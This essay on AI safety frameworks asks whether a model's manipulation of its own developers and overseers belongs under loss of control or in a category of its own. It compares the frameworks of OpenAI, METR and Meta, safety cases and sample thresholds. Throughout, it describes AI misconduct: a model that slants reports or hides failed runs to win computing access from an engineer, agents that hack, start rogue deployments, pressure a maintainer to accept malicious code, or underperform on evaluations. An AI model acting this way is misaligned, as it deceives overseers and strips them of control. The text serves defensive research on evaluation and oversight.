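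Wiley also notes that the state office in charge of the law can issue regulations, which may add reporting requirements. The office might use that power to ask developers about threats and inducements as well as deception, without waiting for the legislature to amend the definition.

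## A category of its own or a part of loss of control

New York's regulators could ask developers to report threats and bribes without deciding whether these count as manipulation or loss of control. A company writing a safety framework has to decide, because its choice largely determines which tests it runs and which safeguards it uses.

### What a risk category is for

A risk category commits a company to act on certain test results. OpenAI won't release a model that reaches the High threshold in a tracked category until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches Critical needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. Staff describe the safeguards and the evidence that they work in a Safeguards Report, which, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, guides the decision to deploy. Staff can still worry about a danger that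 has no category, but no test result obliges them to act on it.

A category therefore names an outcome to prevent, tells staff what to measure, and links the measurements to safeguards. That suggests four tests for any proposed arrangement:

1. *Distinct harm*: is the outcome different from those that other categories cover?
2. *Distinct measurements*: would the tests for other categories miss it?
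3. *Distinct safeguards*: does preventing it take different measures?
4. *No gaps or double counting*: does every serious scenario have a place on the list, and only one?

A category can be worth having even if it fails one of these criteria. For example, biological weapons and cyber attacks could both kill thousands of people, but they need different tests.

Leaving a scenario out of every category is worse than counting it twice, because probably nobody will look for a scenario that is left out. Counting it twice mostly wastes effort and distorts totals. Suppose a company estimates a 3% yearly chance of severe harm from loss of control, including 1% from manipulated staff. If it lists that 1% again under manipulation and adds up its categories, it gets 4%, an error that is easy to correct. The wasted effort could be expensive, though. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging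 Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%, and no company would want to pay for two sets of monitors to read the same conversations.

A company could give manipulation its own category or include it in loss of control. It could also measure persuasion as a capability and use the result in several categories, or divide manipulation according to whether a person or the AI system directs it.

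### Lost control as the harm

The argument for counting manipulation as part of loss of control is that the harm doesn't depend on the method. In the test case, the model gets its machines through persuasion, but the company would be in the same danger if the model had used a stolen password. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* cites work that treats loss of control as a harm in itself, alongside deaths and financial losses. It also describes *control inversion*, in which an AI system comes to control the people who are supposed to control it. An engineer who grants permissions because of a model's slanted reports is a small example.

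The model has also wronged the engineer, who would have a grievance even if the extra machines caused no harm. But that grievance is not a disaster of the sort that companies draw up lists of severe risks to prevent.

Safeguards also favour treating manipulation of developers and overseers as part of loss of control. OpenAI now organises its protections by stage, with one safety review before a model moves from research to employee use and another before it reaches outside users. It relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring during research, then increasingly on alignment and system-level controls as the model gains access. The test case belongs to the stage of employee use, whatever the company calls the risk. Narrow permissions and a quick way to cut off access would help as much in that case as against a model that had hacked its way onto the machines. Requiring a second approver to read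 the logs is a more specific remedy for persuasion, but it is still a rule about internal access. Most of the safeguards that companies list under manipulation concern customers and the public.

A single category also makes it easier to recognize an attempt that combines methods. The Mythos 5 agent that pressured a software maintainer was trying to get malicious code accepted, so a team that studied only its messages or only its code would have understood only part of what it was doing.

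*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes persuasion in its measure of loss of control. It scores a model on its misaligned motives, its capability to cause harm and its ability to evade monitoring, then multiplies the three scores. Persuasion is one of five aspects of evading monitoring, along with situational awareness, deliberate underperformance, deception and sabotage. Multiplying the scores suits the manipulation of developers, because a persuasive model threatens its developer only if it also has an aim of its own and can use what it gains by persuasion.

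Huang and colleagues then ran 13 models through 400 simulated cases. They counted a case as a failure when the model achieved a harmful objective without the monitor catching it. The models' overall scores correlated strongly with their average failure rates (0.84), but scores and failures correlated less strongly scenario by scenario (0.57).

### What tests for loss of control can miss

The monitor in those simulations was GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, which read the record of each run after it had finished. The results therefore show how well the score predicts whether a model will get past another model, but not whether the model could persuade an engineer. In the test case, an audit after the fact would also come too late to stop the engineer making the change.

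Counting manipulation as part of loss of control can also hide a change in a model's ability to persuade. If the five aspects of evading monitoring count equally and a model scores 0.3 on each, tripling its persuasion score to 0.9 raises its average only to 0.42. When Huang and colleagues study a particular scenario, they avoid this problem by using only the aspects that define it, but this requires someone to choose a scenario in which persuasion matters.

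Other assessments of loss of control also concentrate on technical ability. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR examined whether agents inside these companies might try to start a *rogue deployment*, in which agents run on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission, and whether they could succeed. It concluded that the agents plausibly could have started small rogue deployments but couldn't have made them highly robust.

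In the test case, the engineer knows about the extra machines, and an assessor looking for unauthorised access would find that the engineer had approved it. What the model then does with the machines might still count as a rogue deployment, since nobody agreed to that. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) based its findings on evidence that included six benchmarks and eight open-ended tasks. The two tasks it gives as examples are hacking METR's own infrastructure and working out how to mimic sunlight. According to *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a machine-made summary and so not very reliable, METR excluded "all forms of indirect undermining of human control" from the pilot. It is unclear whether persuading an engineer would count as indirect.

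Treating manipulation as part of loss of control may achieve little if a company leaves that category vague. NAVER, a South Korean internet company, divides AI risks into misuse and loss of control, and defines the latter as severe disempowerment of the human species. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises NAVER for not subdividing loss of control and for omitting manipulation. An employee who read that definition would be unlikely to connect it with a model's request for forty machines.

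Treating manipulation as part of loss of control raises a different problem when the target is the public. If a political consultant uses a model to mislead voters, the model is doing what the consultant wants, and nobody has lost control of it. A company that classed all manipulation as loss of control would have to leave this case out or widen the category to include successful propaganda.

A separate category would fill that gap. Deceiving voters is a distinct harm, and measuring it requires human participants. Safeguards against it, such as restrictions on political campaigning, do not prevent cyber attacks. A separate category also makes changes in ability easier to notice. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) assesses persuasion and manipulation under their own heading and reports that recent reasoning models are significantly better at them than earlier generations.

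But a separate category doesn't guarantee that anyone will test a model's influence on staff. OpenAI's old persuasion scale and Google's manipulation threshold were both separate categories, and neither was designed with the company's own engineers in mind. If a company assumes that its manipulation team has covered every kind of persuasion, the people who assess loss of control may ignore persuasion.

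### Dividing manipulation by who directs it

One way to classify both the voters' case and the engineer's is to ask who is directing the manipulation. A case counts as misuse if a person is using the model to manipulate someone, and as loss of control if the model is pursuing an aim of its own.

Companies often can't tell who is directing a model, and sometimes there is no clear answer. Finding the operator of the agent that attacked the matplotlib maintainer didn't settle who had decided on the attack. AISI set the Mythos 5 agent a task, and the agent invented people in order to complete it. In a more ordinary case, a manager might tell a model to get a project more machines by Friday. If the model leaves the failed runs out of its report, it is making the request at the manager's direction but has chosen the deception itself.

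This division doesn't help much with measurement either. A model that can mislead an engineer for a fraudster can probably do it for its own ends, so the teams studying each category might run the same study, or each might leave it to the other. Some safeguards address only one category, such as banning a fraudster's account or retraining a misaligned model, but a second approver who reads the logs could stop either kind of manipulation. Dividing cases by who directed them therefore works better after an incident, when investigators have some idea of each party's aims, than as a rule for deciding which models to test.

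### Cyber capability as a precedent

Companies already treat hacking both as a category of its own and as a means of escape. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face using abilities that cyber tests are meant to measure. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a single High result in cybersecurity under the company's 2025 framework calls for safeguards against misuse and probably also against misalignment in the model itself.

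On 18 August 2026, OpenAI made the same connection in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It cited the Hugging Face breach and the early evidence about Astra's hacking ability together as reasons to strengthen monitoring, alignment and containment throughout training. OpenAI could do this without first deciding whether hacking is a misuse problem or a control problem.

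Persuasion could work the same way. A company would measure it as a capability, then use the result in assessing both harm to the public and loss of control. This wouldn't be double counting, because the capability isn't itself a harm and each assessment would estimate a different outcome.

The comparison has limits because persuasion depends on the listener, whereas a flaw in a server can be exploited in the same way whether a criminal or a misaligned model is behind the attack. Google DeepMind's researchers found that success on one topic poorly predicted success on another, and an engineer who has relied on a model for months is very different from a stranger paid to chat with it. A study of the public therefore can't replace a study of staff. The company could use the same methods and model versions for both, but it would need different participants and a different task.

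Hacking is also much easier to test, because the target is software and a company can repeat an automated test thousands of times. This affects what a company should do when it is unsure whether a model is dangerous. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, after running evaluations and consulting experts, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. If a company applied the same standard to the manipulation of staff, it would have to treat almost every capable model as dangerous, because no established test could rule the danger out.

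Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* starts from scenarios instead of capabilities. It sets thresholds by how substantially a model would contribute to a threat scenario that could be enough to cause a catastrophe. If a company added a scenario like the test case to such a list, it would have to consider the model's persuasiveness, the trust it had earned and its technical skill together, which would help it assess a model that is only fairly good at several things. But the method doesn't cover a danger that nobody has written a scenario for, and it is easy to overlook the catastrophe that might follow from forty extra machines.

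### A named part of the safety case

Dassanayake and colleagues propose that every safety case for internal deployment should contain a dedicated part on manipulation. In their example, a developer that claims its model won't copy its own weights out of the company must show separately that the model won't do so by cyber attack and that it won't do so by manipulating staff. This makes manipulation a named item inside loss of control, on the same level as hacking, without asking companies to add a category. The developer can argue that the model is unable to manipulate staff successfully (inability), that safeguards would stop it (control), or that it wouldn't try (trustworthiness).

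The main advantage is that reviewers can easily see when a claim has no evidence to support it, whereas a general assessment of loss of control can omit persuasion without anyone noticing. OpenAI says it has introduced safety cases since the Hugging Face breach, so at least one large developer already has a document that could include a claim about persuasion.

The example would need changes to cover the test case, in which the model tries to obtain machines rather than its own weights. A developer could add a claim that the model won't obtain access that a fully informed engineer would have refused, which borrows from Tarsney's definition of manipulation. A claim that the model won't obtain unauthorised computing power would not be enough, because the engineer's approval makes the machines authorised. The proposal also covers only employees, so a safety case could easily omit outside evaluators,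 software maintainers and officials.

Evidence that a model cannot manipulate its overseers would be hard to collect. Dassanayake and colleagues think that realistic tests of manipulation require human participants, and they noted in 2025 that nobody had tested whether a model could use manipulation to disable oversight or exfiltrate its weights. As an example, they suggest a developer might aim for 99% confidence that a model succeeds in fewer than 0.1% of attempts at each task. If every attempt fails, this takes about 4,600 independent attempts, because 0.999⁴⁶⁰⁰ is about 1%. One success raises the number to about 6,600. Online studies of the public have been that large, but few companies could spare so many engineers for every new model. Reusing the same engineers would require fewer people, but they would be on their guard after the first attempt.

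Even that standard could be too weak. A model that made 1,000 independent attempts in a year, each with a 0.1% chance of success, would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A developer would therefore also need to show that its safeguards work, especially for irreversible decisions.

Dassanayake and colleagues also describe indirect evidence that is easier to gather. A developer could test whether a model lacks abilities that manipulation requires, such as situational awareness, planning, and working out what other people believe and want. Companies already test for situational awareness when they assess loss of control, so they could reuse that result. Dassanayake and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is weaker, partly because strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. A trusted model might need very little of any of these abilities to write a one-sided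 report. Low scores on either these tests or direct tests of manipulation could also mean that the model did badly on purpose, which would itself be manipulation of the evaluators.

### Thresholds side by side

A framework can mention persuasion under both headings. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template written from the point of view of an imaginary developer. It mostly follows the EU's Code of Practice, and METR doesn't present it as an ideal framework.

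The November 2025 version has a *sabotage* tier under loss of control, for models that could undermine their developer's critical work, for example by subverting monitoring or setting up lasting rogue copies with substantial computing power. A model falls in this tier if it meets any one of six conditions, one of which is extreme or superhuman ability in a narrow field such as cybersecurity or persuasion. Harmful manipulation comes next under its own heading, which gives the Code's definition but leaves the threshold blank. The safeguards there include a usage policy, monitoring for political propaganda and coordination with companies that build on the model.

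So persuasion appears under both headings, with different safeguards under each, which is roughly how OpenAI treats hacking. But the engineer in the test case could still be missed, since a model doesn't need extreme persuasive ability to win the trust of someone it works with every day. For loss of control, the August version suggests tests of AI research, self-replication and stealth, and for manipulation it suggests two studies of persuasion, one of them on propaganda. Neither list includes a test of influence on staff. METR's example of a model acquiring extra computing power doesn't involve such influence either, since the model uses security flaws rather than making a request.

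METR's timing suits the test case better. The hypothetical developer runs lighter tests before giving a model new tools or letting new teams use it. A company could easily run them before substantial increases in computing power too.

A developer could complete the template by writing a threshold for each heading. In this table the safeguards come from METR's template, while the thresholds and choice of participants are only illustrations:

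| | Loss of control | Harmful manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Engineers approve the model's unjustified requests more often than a trusted colleague's | The model changes people's high-stakes decisions more than the best human persuaders do |
| Participants | Engineers who have worked with the model for several weeks | Members of the public |
| When to test | Before internal use, and before new tools or wider access | Before public release |
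| Safeguards | Limited permissions, human oversight of high-stakes decisions, monitoring of the model's reasoning | Usage policy, monitoring of conversations, coordination with downstream companies |

A trusted colleague is a realistic baseline for the first threshold, since companies already accept some risk that employees will mislead one another. The baseline isn't generous, because a model can make many more requests than a colleague can. The human oversight listed as a safeguard also needs more detail, because the engineer's approval was a form of it and the model got round it. Whoever oversees an important decision should have evidence that didn't come from the model.

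A model could cross either threshold without crossing the other. A trusted model with little skill at persuasion might cross only the first, while a highly persuasive model might pose little danger inside the company if staff gave it no tools and never relied on its work.

### Which conclusion needs evidence about the public

If a few people can expand what a model is allowed to do, and a misaligned model would have both reason and ability to influence them, its developer should test for that influence and guard against it before staff come to rely on the model. This would be true even if no AI system ever swung an election. The argument supports naming the manipulation of overseers within loss of control and giving it its own tests. By itself, it doesn't support a separate category, because all the harm it describes comes from losing control of the model.

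Supporters of a separate category also have to show that models can change important decisions the public makes outside experiments, that the resulting harm could be as severe as the others on the list, that it would last or be hard to correct in time, and that developers can do something useful about it. The large experiments give some support to the first claim, but the effects faded, which counts against the third. This evidence has little bearing on the engineer, so even if OpenAI was right to stop tracking persuasion of the public, it could have been wrong to leave the manipulation of its staff without a threshold.

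Some influence on the public also belongs under loss of control, such as a misaligned model's campaign for a law that would stop its developer from altering it. A company would miss this case if it defined its loss-of-control item as "manipulation of staff", but would cover it with "manipulation that weakens people's control of the model". The broader definition would still leave the consultant's propaganda under misuse or in a category of its own.
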